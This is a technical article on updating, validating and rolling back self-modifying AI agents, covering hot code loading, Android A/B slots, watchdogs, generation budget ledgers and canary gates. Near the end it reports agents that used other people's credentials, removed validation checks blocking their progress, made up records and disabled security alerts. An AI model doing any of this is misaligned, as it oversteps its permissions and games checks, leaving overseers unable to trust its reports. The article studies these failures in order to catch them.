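The simplest way to switch is to stop the old process and start the new build on the same files. The AWS article *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes such an update as atomic when the software is one process on one machine, because two versions never run at once. But stopping the old process loses everything in its memory, including any open connections and half-finished jobs. Exo loses little when it replaces its executor, because the history and the sandbox are outside the executor.

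A blue-green exchange avoids most of the downtime by starting the new installation before the old one stops. AWS lists near-instant rollback among the advantages of this method, as well as no data loss for stateless services, which keep nothing between requests. The disadvantages are the cost of running two installations and the difficulty of managing state, of which an agent has a great deal. The new installation must not act until the switch, and the old one must stop acting at that point, or customers could get two replies.

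### Two loaded versions in Erlang

Erlang is a programming language whose runtime can replace code while a program is running. Erlang/OTP's *Compilation and Code Loading* explains that the runtime can hold two versions of each module, "current" and "old". Loading a new version makes it current and the previous one old, and both can run at the same time.

A process keeps running the old code until it makes a fully qualified call, one that names both the module and the function, such as m:loop() instead of loop(). These calls always go to the current version, so the programmer can put one at the top of a loop, where the process has finished one message and not yet started the next.

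If somebody loads a third version, the runtime removes the oldest one and kills any process still running it. An agent that edits itself often could therefore make two quick edits and kill a long job that began before the first edit.

A process that switches to the new code keeps its data, which may be in a form that code does not expect. A contributor to the forum thread *Does hot code-swapping come for free?* points out that the programmer must write a function, code_change, to convert the data.

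### Converting the state of a running program

*Dynamic software updating* is the general name for changing a program's code while it runs and carrying its state over to the new version. Shen and Bazzi (2015), in *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates*, describe the conversion as a function:

δ(m, s) = (m′, s′)

Here m is the old program's internal state and s is the step it has reached. The function returns a state m′ for the new program and the step s′ where it should continue. It has to translate the data and find the right place in the new code.

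The code that translates the data is called a *state transformer*. Suppose the old build stores each promise as a sentence, such as "send Ms Ortiz her invoice at ten". The new build stores a customer, a task, a time and a mark that shows whether the task is done. The old sentences don't record whether a task is done, so the transformer has to infer it, perhaps from the Sent folder. If it marks every promise as unfinished, the assistant will send all the old invoices again, even though each build works correctly on its own data.

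In *Kitsune*, Hayden, Saur and colleagues (2014) present a tool that uses short specifications from the programmer to generate state transformers for C programs. They used it to update six open-source programs, which needed few changes and lost essentially no speed.

The switch also has to happen at a *safe update point*, a place in the program where changing versions cannot leave one operation half done by the old code and half by the new. The developer can mark such points, or mark blocks that must run entirely on one version, as *A Calculus of Consistent Component-based Software Updates* (2010) describes. As with forking, the time between a tool call and its result is a bad time to switch, here because the new code might receive a result in the old tool's format. A natural safe point is just after the agent records the result.

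Shen and Bazzi treat past inputs and outputs as fixed, and they convert nothing outside the program because the update is not allowed to change the program's environment. The new version should accept every input the old one accepted and, except for bug fixes, respond in the same way. The classes of change they define as backward compatible covered an average of 32% of the program changes they studied. Bug fixes are difficult because the old version may already have acted incorrectly. If it promised a customer $50 instead of $20, the corrected version still has to deal with that promise.

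Most agents can avoid dynamic updating if they keep their history and notes on disk, where a restarted agent can read them. The notes may need converting for the new version, but nobody has to work out where in the new code to resume. Dynamic updating is more useful when the process holds something it cannot reload, such as a long-open session on another machine.

### Confirming that the new version works

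A new build can pass every test on a fork and still fail to start in the live installation, for instance because a setting differs there. The supervisor should therefore keep the old build ready until the new one has confirmed that it works.

Android phones have long done this with two *slots*, each of which holds a full set of system files. Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes the original scheme, now labelled "legacy". Each slot can have three marks:

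- *bootable*: it contains a system that the phone can start
- *active*: the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, will try it next
- *successful*: its system has started and passed its checks.

Suppose the phone is running from slot B. An update then goes as follows:

1. The phone marks slot B successful and slot A unbootable, because A is about to hold incomplete data.
2. It writes the update to A, then reads the files back and compares them with the expected fingerprint.
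3. If the update includes a post-install program, the phone runs it from the new system while the old system is still in charge. An error here cancels the update.
4. The phone marks A active, but not yet successful.
5. At the next restart, the bootloader starts A. A program called update_verifier checks the new system's files for corruption and then marks A successful.
6. If A still lacks that mark after several attempts, the bootloader marks it unbootable and returns to B.

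The old system returns unless the new one reports success, so the rollback doesn't depend on anyone detecting a failure and works even if the new system is too broken to report anything.

The phone runs the check before its Java services start, because those services could make irreversible changes that would prevent a safe rollback. An email assistant could take the same precaution by saving its replies as drafts until the supervisor confirms the new build.

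Android's check only detects corrupted files, so a bad program can still pass. Before an update, the phone marks its current slot successful even if the user interface keeps crashing, as long as it can start applying the update, on the reasoning that new software can fix the rest. A self-modifying agent should protect its update path for the same reason. Cambrian, Loom's successor, does not test this path.

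Erlang has a smaller version of this confirmation. A module can name a function that runs when the module loads, and if it returns anything but "ok", the runtime unloads the new code and keeps the current version. According to Erlang/OTP, before release 19 the runtime had already replaced the current version by the time the function failed, so a failed load could leave no working version reachable.

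### Why the watchdog must be independent

A version that hangs cannot run its own recovery code. Exo's protected history would survive a hung executor, but Krentsel and colleagues point out that something independent must have the authority to stop the executor and activate a fallback. A program that does this, called a *watchdog*, restores the old build unless the new one reports in time.

The "still running" signal should depend on real work. If a separate thread sends it every five seconds while the main loop is stuck, the watchdog won't detect the failure. The timing also has to suit both versions. AWS gives the example of a change that makes servers send this signal every ten seconds instead of every five. Servers still running the old version time out after five seconds, treat the updated servers as failed, and close the connection. A watchdog with a fixed five-second limit would likewise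 reject a working agent that signals every ten seconds.

In *Forking Myself*, an AI agent called Damon describes how its switch to a new build went wrong. Damon runs on OpenClaw, a framework that provides its messaging, tools and web interface. In early February 2026, Damon moved from the packaged version of OpenClaw to a build made from its own copy of the source code.

After the new build passed a quick test, Damon restarted the service through systemd, the Linux program that starts and monitors background services. A child process of OpenClaw's gateway had kept running after its parent exited, and it held the network port that the new service needed. The same process was running Damon's session, so whenever Damon killed it to free the port, the session carrying out the migration ended too. Damon then began the next session without knowing how far the migration had got.

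Damon spent several cycles on the port before reading the log, which showed that the service was starting the gateway with --foreground, an option the new build did not have. Each restart produced a working child process, and then the parent exited with an error. systemd treated this as a crash and restarted the service. Damon corrected the start command and set systemd to stop child processes along with their parent. Before every restart, Damon now writes a file recording what it was doing, why it is restarting and what to check afterwards.

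systemd was independent of the agent, but it was monitoring the parent while the child did the work. A watchdog therefore has to check the process that actually serves requests, and which build that process is running. Damon later added the short identifier of the git commit to the version number, which would make the second check easy. The supervisor should also carry out the switch itself, so that stopping the old agent does not stop the migration.

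A few hours later, another of Damon's edits made the gateway crash every ten seconds, because an outdated build file had caused the compiler to produce the wrong kind of module. Starting that build once on a spare port before it went live would have exposed the fault.

### What a rollback restores

Exo can roll back its code, its data and its sandbox separately:

| Part | How Exo restores it | When this would help |
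|---|---|---|
| Executor code | Reactivates an earlier version through the guardian | A new tool gives wrong answers |
| Durable data | Forks the history at an earlier event, or retrieves an earlier version of a memory or file | The agent has saved a false lesson |
| Sandbox | Restores a snapshot | A command has deleted packages that the task needs |

Separate rollback lets the agent drop a bad edit without losing the work it has done since. The history also records the failed version and the rollback, so the agent can avoid repeating the edit.

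But restoring only the code pairs the old code with the current state, a combination that may never have run before. For example, if Loom returned to its old read_file, the conversation would again mix numbered and unnumbered files.

*You can't have a rollback button* argues that a running web application has no versions to return to, only a current state that includes its code and everything the code interacts with. This claim seems too strong for an edit that only changes how a tool displays text, but it is much more convincing once the new version has written to a database or dealt with customers.

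None of Exo's rollbacks reverses effects outside the system. After a rollback, a customer has still read the message, and the company still has to ask for a mistaken payment back. Restoring old data can also make the assistant repeat an action. Suppose the supervisor saves the assistant's state at 9:16 and promotes the new build, and the assistant pays the $20 refund at 9:20. At 9:30 the supervisor finds a fault and restores everything from 9:16. The refund is still marked as owed in the restored notes, so the assistant pays it again. The supervisor could prevent this by restoring only the code, or by comparing the notes with the bank's records before the assistant resumes work.

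### Data that the old version cannot read

A rollback that keeps the current data can fail if the new version has changed the data's format. AWS found that the most common obstacle to rollback is a change in how programs store or exchange data. For instance, if a new version starts compressing its files, the old one cannot read them.

Amazon's solution is to split the change into two releases. In AWS's example, a service changes its storage from one text format, XML, to another, JSON:

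| Build | Can read | Writes | Safe rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | XML | XML | – |
| V2, "prepare" | XML and JSON | XML | To V1 |
| V3, "activate" | XML and JSON | JSON | To V2, but not V1 |

V2 changes nothing visible, but it gives V3 a version to fall back to. Amazon usually waits a few days between releasing V2 and V3 to be confident that it will not need V1 again. Later versions must keep reading XML until a program has rewritten every old file.

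Waiting days would not suit an agent that edits itself as often as Exo. The supervisor could count completed tasks instead of days. It should also record which formats each build can read, to determine how far back it can roll. Erlang/OTP's *Release Handling* describes a similar record, in which each release lists the earlier versions it can replace and the ones it can return to, with a separate script for each direction.

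Some additions do not need two releases. If the old build keeps fields it does not recognise when it rewrites a record, it can work on newer data without erasing them.

AWS also tests rollbacks by installing a change on about half the servers in a test environment, then on all of them, and then rolling it back, with normal work running throughout. A canary trial can include a simple version of this test. After the candidate has finished its tasks on the fork, the supervisor starts the old build on the state the candidate left behind and gives that build one extra job, which checks that the fallback works before anyone needs it.

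### Which version still has authority?

After a switch, the old process may still be running with valid credentials, as Damon's orphan was. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent that may spend 100 units produces two successors, and a check approves each separately for the same limit, so together they can spend 200.

Zhu and Wang prevent this by giving authority to a *generation* instead of to the code. A generation has its own number, a recorded parent and a share of the original budget. If the same code starts twice, it counts as two generations. A ledger outside the agents records every share, and a broker checks each payment or other protected action against the ledger before letting it through. The rules are:

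- **Replacement:** one ledger transaction ends the old generation's authority and activates the new one, which receives at most what the old one had left.
- **Forking:** one transaction ends the parent's authority and divides what remains among its children.
- **Rollback:** the earlier code returns as a new generation, with a new number and a new approval. It receives at most what the current generation has left.

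In every case, approval must come from somebody whom the proposer does not control. The budget always satisfies

C + Σ b ≤ B

where C is everything that all generations have spent, Σ b is what the active generations have left, and B is the original grant. For example:

| Event | Spent so far | Left to active generations |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 starts | 0 | 100 |
| Generation 1 spends 30 | 30 | 70 |
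| Generation 2 replaces it | 30 | 70 |
| Generation 2 spends 20 | 50 | 50 |
| The first build returns as generation 3 | 50 | 50 |
| Generation 3 forks into 4 and 5 | 50 | 30 + 20 |

If the rollback had also restored the old budget record, the first build would have had 70 units again, and the total could have reached 120.

"Fork" here means that both children go live. A canary under test has no authority until the supervisor promotes it. To try the candidate on a small share of live work, the supervisor would have to end the live generation and split its budget between two new ones, one running the old build and the other running the candidate. Zhu and Wang's general model allows this, but their prototype lets only one active generation hold each type of permission, so the two could not both send payments.

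The broker doesn't have to find old processes. Under this scheme, it would have refused the next protected action by Damon's orphan, but the orphan could have kept running and would still have held the port.

The scheme can also prevent the double refund. Each request carries an identifier, and if the agent repeats a request with the same identifier, the broker returns the original receipt without paying again. This works only if the restored assistant produces the same identifier, for example by deriving it from the refund's case number. If it generated a new random identifier, the broker would treat the refund as a new payment.

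An operator can also revoke a generation, which removes the authority of all its descendants, even those that were offline at the time. A restored build counts as a child of the faulty generation it replaces, so if the operator revokes that generation, the restored build loses its authority too and needs a new grant from outside. If only the code is bad, the operator can replace the build without revoking the generation.

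Zhu and Wang's prototype decided all 32 of their test cases correctly. A simpler rule, which checked each generation separately against a fixed limit, got 29 right and missed cases such as the duplicated budget. They then interrupted a replacement at 16 points. The ledger recovered with the old generation active 12 times and the new one four times, and never with both or neither. These are the researchers' own cases, and the prototype does not verify who is making a request or handle a ledger spread over several machines.

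The guarantee also depends on every protected action passing through the broker. If the old assistant still has the mailbox password in memory, it can send mail without going through the broker. The supervisor should change the password at each switch or, better, keep it in the broker so that no version has it.

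## Which faults has validation caught when it was measured?

A fault that the gate catches never needs a rollback, and some faults take much less effort to catch than others. This table lists six kinds of fault, starting with the easiest to catch.

| Fault | Cheapest check that finds it | Needs a real language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed build | Build the program, or import every module | No |
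| Failed start | Start the program in a sandbox | No |
| Broken tool protocol | Run the agent's loop with scripted model replies | No |
| Failed test | Run the test suite | Usually not |
| Regression on another task | Give the agent tasks that the old build completed | Yes |
| Higher cost or delay | Measure those same runs beside a baseline copy | Yes |

The supervisor should run the checks in this order and stop at the first failure, because a candidate that can't start will also fail every later check. The default guardian of Krentsel and colleagues runs only the first check. Cost and delay come last because they show up only when the agent does real work, but a supervisor already running tasks can measure them with little extra work.

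*ModularRSI* (2026) describes a system that improves the parts of a harness separately and puts each edit through three checks. A program first checks the imports and interfaces. A language model then reads the diff for solutions that suit only the current tasks. Finally, the edited harness runs on two randomly chosen tasks, to expose crashes and breaches of the expected protocol. Two tasks may be enough to catch faults that affect every task, but they are a poor test for regressions, because they would have a 64% chance (0.8²) of missing a fault that affects one task in five.

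*AgentDevel* (2026) identifies regressions by comparing results task by task. Let pₜ(x) be 1 if version t passes example x and 0 if it fails. Then:

regressions = {x : pₜ(x) = 1 and pₜ₊₁(x) = 0}

fixes = {x : pₜ(x) = 0 and pₜ₊₁(x) = 1}

A candidate that fixes five examples and breaks five others has the same total score as the old build, but the first set shows the regressions. Yu and colleagues saw this problem with a skill, a reusable instruction that their system had added to a harness. The skill defined a default behaviour with an exception, something like "report success unless the specification says otherwise". It fixed the task it was written for but broke two unrelated ones.

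### A smoke test without a language model

Harmony Harness, the system of Yu and colleagues, puts each new version through a smoke test before giving it any real tasks. The test makes no model calls and starts no benchmark containers, so it takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. It has three stages:

1. **Import.** A program imports the whole package and then each module separately, because some modules load only when the agent first needs them. It also checks that the evaluator can still start the agent and that the prompt still has a place for the task.
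2. **Scripted run.** The harness starts in a dummy environment and handles a prepared model reply. The self-test described earlier then runs the agent's full loop of tool calls with a scripted stand-in for the model. It also checks the descriptions of the tools and the format of the messages to each model provider.
3. **Static check.** A program compares each function call with the function's definition, including on branches that the scripted run never reached. This stage also looks for deleted self-tests.

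The system also rejects a version that is identical to its parent.

The second stage catches faults that an ordinary start-up check would miss. For example, if an edit makes the harness drop the results of its tool calls, the program still starts, but a provider that requires a result for every call rejects the next request. If the harness also hides the error, the supervisor has to run a full evaluation to reveal one malformed message. A scripted model that called compact_context once would also have exposed the missing parameter in Ouroboros.

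The stand-in model follows its script regardless of the prompt, so the smoke test can't show how a real model will respond to an edit. In a small experiment by Yu and colleagues, the starting harness solved four of six tasks, but a third-generation version that had passed the smoke test solved only two. They don't report how many versions each stage rejected, so the case for the smoke test depends on the kinds of fault it can find and how little it takes to run.

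### Rules that fix one failure and cause another

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, measured how often a change that fixes one failure causes another. Their agent writes rules for itself, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action". It doesn't edit its code, and the model's weights stay fixed, so the results apply most directly to edits of prompts and notes.

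The Self-Healing Harness scores the agent after every turn to detect when it has stopped making progress or its score has dropped well below its earlier peak. If a more detailed score confirms the problem, the system saves the session as a test case and posts a notice. The agent can then read the record and write a rule. The rule takes effect immediately on a trial basis, including in live sessions, but stays in force only if it passes the gate. A bad rule can therefore affect real work during its trial, unlike a bad change tested in a canary on a fork.

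#### The admission rule

The gate replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two *protected cases*. A protected case is a saved session together with the measures on which it scored well. Each measure, such as task completion or whether the agent chose the right tools, runs from 0 to 1.

Let Δⱼ(s) be the new score minus the recorded score for measure j in session s, and let t be the measure that the rule is supposed to improve. The gate promotes the rule if

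Δₜ(s) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failure case, and

Δⱼ(s) > −0.05 for every replayed session and every measure.

The second condition takes priority. A rule that improves its target by 0.30 still fails if it lowers any other score by 0.05.

*GUI-HARVEST* (2026) describes a self-improving harness for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The harness's gate has no such margin. It runs each candidate several times on two sets of tasks, and the average score must not fall on either set and must rise on at least one. A slightly better candidate can easily fail this test through bad luck. If ties are rare, a candidate exactly as good as the current harness will score lower on at least one set about 75% of the time. A margin of 0.05 tolerates some noise, but it also lets through a rule that lowers the score by slightly less than 0.05.

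#### What the gate rejected

Tayebati and colleagues compared the agent with and without the Self-Healing Harness in 16 pairs of runs. They used two OpenAI models (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) and two from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5) on four sets of tasks from three benchmark families:

- 168 tasks from AppWorld
- 10 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench
- 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which the agent holds a conversation and uses tools.

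The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the gate promoted 1,244 and rejected 1,062. Replay decided 803 of these cases:

| Result of the replay | Rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Improved the target and harmed no protected case | 420 | Promoted |
| Improved the target but harmed a protected case | 211 | Rejected |
| Did not improve the target | 172 | Rejected |

Of the 631 rules that improved the failure they were written for, 211 (a third) also harmed something that had worked and were rejected on replay. They made up 55% of the 383 replay rejections. A gate that retested only the original failure would have accepted all 631. Some of the harm was large, including one fall of 0.60 in task completion.

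The true share of harmful rules could be higher, because the gate tested each rule on at most two protected cases and didn't choose them for their relevance to the rule. For example, it might have tested a rule about deleting files on two sessions in which the agent deleted nothing.

It could also be lower, because the gate compared each replay with an old recording instead of a baseline copy. The failure cases were collected after scoring badly, and the protected measures qualified by scoring well. Even without a new rule, chance would tend to raise the failure cases' scores on replay and lower the protected measures' scores. The replay also included any rules adopted since the recording, so one of those could have caused the fall.

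Five sessions with four measures each give 20 chances for a score to drop. If chance alone produced a drop of 0.05 in 2% of these cases, independently, a harmless rule would fail about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same result. Replaying the same sessions without the new rule would have shown how many of the 211 failures were due to chance.

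#### The path with no test for side effects

When replay is unavailable or remains inconclusive, the gate runs a *forward trial* over the next three live sessions. The gate promotes the rule if the failure does not recur, or if the failure rate falls by at least 0.05. A forward trial has no protected cases, so it cannot detect side effects.

The test is also easy to pass. If the system has no earlier failure rate, it uses 100%, and the rule then fails only if the problem occurs in all three sessions. If the problem normally occurs in half of all sessions, a rule that does nothing would pass seven times out of eight (1 − 0.5³).

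Terminal-Bench used only forward trials, because each replay would have required rebuilding the task's environment. Its four runs produced 70 rules, and the gate promoted all of them. On the other benchmarks, forward trials rejected some rules. Forward trials could not detect side effects, but overall they decided 1,503 of the 2,306 cases, including 824 of the 1,244 promotions (about two thirds).

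The airline runs also had a fault in the test equipment, much like Loom's early failures. The researchers had set the replay limit in agent turns, but the benchmark counted individual messages. Many replays stopped before they reached the behaviour under test.

#### Did the agents do better?

The average task score was higher with the Self-Healing Harness in all 16 pairs, by between 0.004 and 0.146. Only two of these gains had 95% intervals that excluded zero: GPT-5.6 Terra's rise from 0.701 to 0.723 on AppWorld and Claude Sonnet 5's gain of 0.032 on the retail tasks. The agreement across all 16 pairs suggests that the system as a whole helps a little.

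The comparison does not show that the gate helps, because the agents in the baseline runs wrote no rules. The gain could come from the rules, the failure notices, or the extra turns the agents took. Isolating the gate's effect would require running the same system with every rule adopted immediately. Tayebati and colleagues designed this test but did not run it. They expect an ungated agent to collect rules faster and suffer more regressions, especially late in a run. They acknowledge that some of the rejected rules might have been harmless in live use.

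Even that experiment would not retest the same 211 rules, because once an ungated agent had adopted its first bad rule, it would meet different failures and write different rules. The experiment could only compare overall results.

#### When accepted rules pile up

The clearest decline came from GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld. The table shows how much its score differed from the baseline on the same tasks in each quarter of the run.

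| Quarter of the run | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|
| First | +0.017 |
| Second | +0.009 |
| Third | +0.006 |
| Fourth | −0.016 |

The average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last, and the input per turn grew from 1.50 to 2.52 times the baseline's. Every promoted rule had passed the gate individually. The rules may have conflicted with each other, or the agent may have had too much text to attend to, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

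The Self-Healing Harness has a second check for this problem, which replays all its saved cases with the full set of active rules and reports any score that falls by 0.05 or more. The check missed the decline in Luna's run, which was a smaller loss spread over many tasks. The saved cases also came only from confirmed failures, so they did not represent the agent's ordinary work.

Adding rules doesn't always do harm. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 10 to 47 rules on AppWorld and stayed ahead of its baseline in every quarter. Tayebati and colleagues had quarterly data for five configurations, and three trended upwards while two trended downwards. Luna's decline had a p-value of 0.02, but the chance of at least one result that extreme among five unrelated tests is about 10%. The decline is reasonable evidence that approved changes can interact badly, but one run isn't enough to establish how often they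 do.

Edits to code can interact in the same way. *ModularRSI* validates changes to separate modules and then combines them, which can introduce duplicated mechanisms or conflicting behaviour. Its agent then reads records of the whole harness running and tries to remove the conflicts.

#### What it cost

The baseline runs cost $177.06. With the Self-Healing Harness, the tasks cost $211.46 and the repairs another $92.90, for a total of $304.36, or 1.72 times the baseline. The difference is about 5.5 cents per proposed rule, though it also covers monitoring and the extra text in the agent's context.

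The delay was worse, as Tayebati and colleagues report that wall-clock time increased roughly 1.7 to 7 times. Their times for individual runs give a slightly different range, from 2.0 times on Terminal-Bench with Terra (from 101 to 202 seconds per trial) to about 8.8 times on the retail tasks with Luna (from 20 to 175 seconds).

Most of this delay came from making the agent wait after each turn while the system scored its work; the replays ran in the background. A supervisor that tests a candidate on a fork while the live instance keeps working could avoid much of the wait, because it needs to run tests only when there is a candidate. The test runs would still use compute.

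### What Ouroboros blocked

Razzhigaev and colleagues report much more experience with edits to real code but measured less about it. Their long-running agent, Hope, made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself, and the 63.5% block rate mentioned earlier covers only the recent ones.

The 63.5% block rate probably does not apply to the whole period. If the panel had blocked 63.5% of all 1,522 attempts, about 556 would have passed, but Hope made 1,085 commits. Either the panel used to block a smaller share of attempts, or many commits were not counted as reviewed attempts. Ouroboros does exempt some commits from review, such as those that restore an earlier approved version.

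A blocked edit may not be faulty. The panel judges edits by reading the diff, and Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report running the blocked versions. A reviewer may object to an edit's style or scope, or may misread it, as Loom's reviewer did when it rejected a sound change because of side effects of the test equipment. One edit can also account for several blocks. If the panel blocks the first two versions of an edit and the third goes live, the block rate for that edit is 67%.

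The approvals are equally hard to interpret. Hope's register of recurring failures lists 40 kinds of error and 659 recurrences, but these totals do not show how many of the errors the panel stopped and how many got past it.

Measuring how often the panel is right would require testing both blocked and approved edits. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an audit of this kind for decisions based on 8 or 48 validation tasks. The audit covered 286 candidates, each run three times on 56 separate tasks. Including runs of the current agents for comparison, it produced 48,720 results. An audit of Ouroboros could start with perhaps 50 blocked and 50 approved edits, each run on a fork beside a baseline copy. If half of the blocked edits were faulty, the 95% margin of error for that share would be about 14 percentage points.

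### Missed faults and false alarms

A gate can err by accepting a faulty build or by rejecting a sound one. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) measures both errors for tests that coding agents write from a specification.

False alarms made up 42–60% of each agent's failures, because the agents' tests required things that the specification did not. For example, Loom's task specified right-aligned line numbers followed by a tab. A test that also required the numbers to be exactly six characters wide would reject a correct read_file. Trying new gates on known builds, as suggested earlier, would expose some of these false alarms.

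*SpecGuardBench* also examined why the agents' tests missed violations. A test might never trigger the violation, or it might trigger it without detecting it. To distinguish these cases, the paper replaced the agents' test scenarios with ones known to expose the violation. This fixed about two thirds of the misses for GPT-5.6 Sol and half for GLM-5.3, but only about a quarter for Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most of those last two agents' misses came from checks that were too weak, so more test scenarios would not have helped much. These fractions are shares of each agent's misses, not the chance that a given test is wrong.

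A test suite can also pass while the system that contains it is faulty. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) lists three versions of an evaluation harness that passed all their own checks:

| Version | Checks passed | Defects present |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 of 15 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 41 of 41 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 62 of 62 | 1 |

Human reviewers working with AI found the first eight defects, and a later AI-assisted review found the ninth. The researchers then built 16 *mutants*, deliberately broken versions that recreate these kinds of defect. The current suite of 64 checks rejects all 16, but it rejected three of them only after the researchers added checks aimed at those three. The result therefore shows that the suite can catch faults its developers already know about, but it is little evidence of how many new faults the suite would catch. When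 the researchers also planted three reworded hints that gave away answers, all 64 checks still passed each time.

When a language model does the scoring, its instructions can also cause false alarms. In an early version of the Self-Healing Harness, the scoring models marked the agent down for using the system's own read-only tools. Tayebati and colleagues found this in 14% of the explanations they sampled, and it produced 31 unjustified scores of zero. After they told the scoring models to treat these tools as neutral, the share fell to 0.17% in a sample of 4,800, with one unjustified zero. Sending the unchanged build through the gate, as suggested earlier for Loom's test rig, could expose this kind of mistake.

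## What can a canary not detect?

Even if the test equipment works and the scoring is right, a gate's decision is based only on what happened during the trial. Krentsel and colleagues showed that every version a gate installs has the properties it checks for, but this guarantee covers only the moment the version goes live.

Some properties that hold during the canary test don't last. An assistant that starts in under five seconds today may need a minute next year, when it has far more notes to load. A canary also tests only a sample. If the email assistant answers 20 test messages correctly, the result establishes that this build answered those messages correctly, on that fork, on that day. It can only help predict whether the build will answer tomorrow's mail correctly.

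No general-purpose checker could make this prediction certain. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send an email. For any program P that sends no email itself, we could write a new program that runs P to the end and then sends one. The new program would send an email exactly when P finishes, so we could use the checker to tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

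Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, but a gate that required such proofs would have to reject most useful edits, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would.

### Rare and slow faults

Some faults occur only when two events coincide, such as a message arriving at the instant the assistant saves its notes. If that happens in one session in 1,000, the chance that it happens in none of 100 test sessions is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Ruling out a fault this frequent with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 sessions without a failure, which would cost about $420 at Exo's 14 cents per task. An assistant that handles 100 sessions a day would have the fault once every ten days on average.

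Causing a rare coincidence on purpose is easier than waiting for it. The supervisor can deliver a message during every save, or test the build on the strangest inputs from the archive, such as the longest thread and the attachment with an unreadable name. These tests find only the faults that somebody suspects. For the others, the supervisor has to keep watching the new build after promotion and keep the old one ready to restore.

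A short trial can miss faults that build up slowly. A program that leaks 1 MB of memory a minute on a machine with 4 GB free crashes after almost three days, but in a ten-minute trial it leaks only 10 MB and nothing fails. The gate can catch the leak by comparing the canary's memory growth with that of a baseline copy. It needs the baseline because a healthy program's memory use also grows at first, as its caches fill. The supervisor can also limit the canary to 50 MB of spare memory, so that the same leak would crash it within an hour. If the program leaks memory with each message it handles, the canary can process three days of mail at full speed to reveal the leak sooner.

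Agents can also fail slowly because the text they send to the language model can grow as they work. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) gave the self-improving agent of Robeyns and colleagues a budget of 800 task evaluations. After 360, the agent repeatedly sent the model more text than it could accept, and made no further edits to itself. A trial of ten tasks would probably not have revealed this fault. Starting the canary from a long saved session puts it closer to the model's input limit.

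### When the world differs from the copy

The world keeps changing after the fork, so test tasks go out of date. Krentsel and colleagues warn that an agent may then keep improving on a measure that no longer reflects its real work.

The copy may also have differed from the real system from the start. A test mail server might accept any number of messages, while the real provider allows 100 an hour. A candidate that splits each long reply into three messages would pass on the copy, then get the company's account blocked on a busy morning. The supervisor can look for such differences by sending the same harmless requests to both servers and comparing the responses. It can also set the test server to enforce the provider's published limits. Neither step reveals an unpublished limit that the requests don't reach.

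Exo's combat training shows how outside conditions can change between runs. The agent repeated the task with a new game character, using the tools it had already built and making no further edits. The second run took about nine hours, longer than the first, because the public game server was busier. Codex and Pi were slower too. But Exo's model cost fell from $3.71 to $1.92. A prediction based on the first run would have been right about cost but wrong about speed.

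A canary also can't detect a later change to the language model, which its provider can replace. Wang and colleagues developed a coding agent with GPT-5-mini and then ran it with the larger GPT-5. It solved 57% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 56.7% for the best human-designed agent with officially checked results in October 2025. So an agent developed with one model can work well with another. But they did not report how the original, unedited agent did with GPT-5, so the result doesn't show how much of the edits' benefit remained. After a model change, the supervisor should test the live build again, even though nobody has edited it.

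Past incidents are a good source of realistic tests. OpenAI had problems with a model that worked on long tasks, so it paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into tests. It found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It also recommends that tests match real work in length and variety. For the email assistant, that would mean including some conversations that last weeks.

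### Faults that need many instances

Suppose a company runs 200 assistants that share a customer database, which accepts 1,000 queries a minute. Each assistant makes three queries a minute, for a total of 600, but an assistant running the new build makes six. One canary adds only three queries a minute, and even a gradual release looks safe until the 134th assistant switches to the new build and pushes the total past 1,000.

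The supervisor could have predicted this by multiplying six queries per assistant by 200 assistants, which gives 1,200 and exceeds the limit. Multiplication works less well when instances affect each other. If the database slows down and every assistant repeats its unanswered queries, the repeats slow it further, and the load grows much faster than the number of assistants. Finding this fault requires a test with many canaries and a deliberately slowed database.

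Two instances can also compete for the same work, like the two assistants with one mailbox. A canary running alone can't reveal this conflict, so the supervisor should run at least two on one test mailbox. It should also run the candidate beside the old build, since both will be live during a gradual release.

Self-modification makes conflicts between instances harder to detect, because instances that edit themselves separately soon run different builds. With 200 builds there are 19,900 pairs, too many to test. A practical alternative is to set one format for everything the instances share and test each build against it. Two builds can still follow that format but have conflicting rules about which instance should answer a message.

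### Harm that the gate does not measure

A gate that measures only success, cost and speed will accept an assistant that handles a refund correctly but includes another customer's address in the same reply.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring, and adversarial auditing, in which agents with a large computing budget search for failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents found models that had used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, and made up records without telling the user. A test that checked only whether the task was finished could have counted all of these as successes.

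In another case Infobae describes, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent applied this to monitoring notifications too and turned off security alerts. A gate that counted alerts would have recorded the drop as an improvement.

The supervisor can catch more problems by recording everything the canary touches, including files, settings, credentials and recipients, and comparing the list with the baseline copy's. For example, an edit to how threads are summarized shouldn't require a new credential, so the gate should hold the candidate if the canary uses one. The list would not show that a reply to the right person was rude, so someone should also read a sample of the canary's work.

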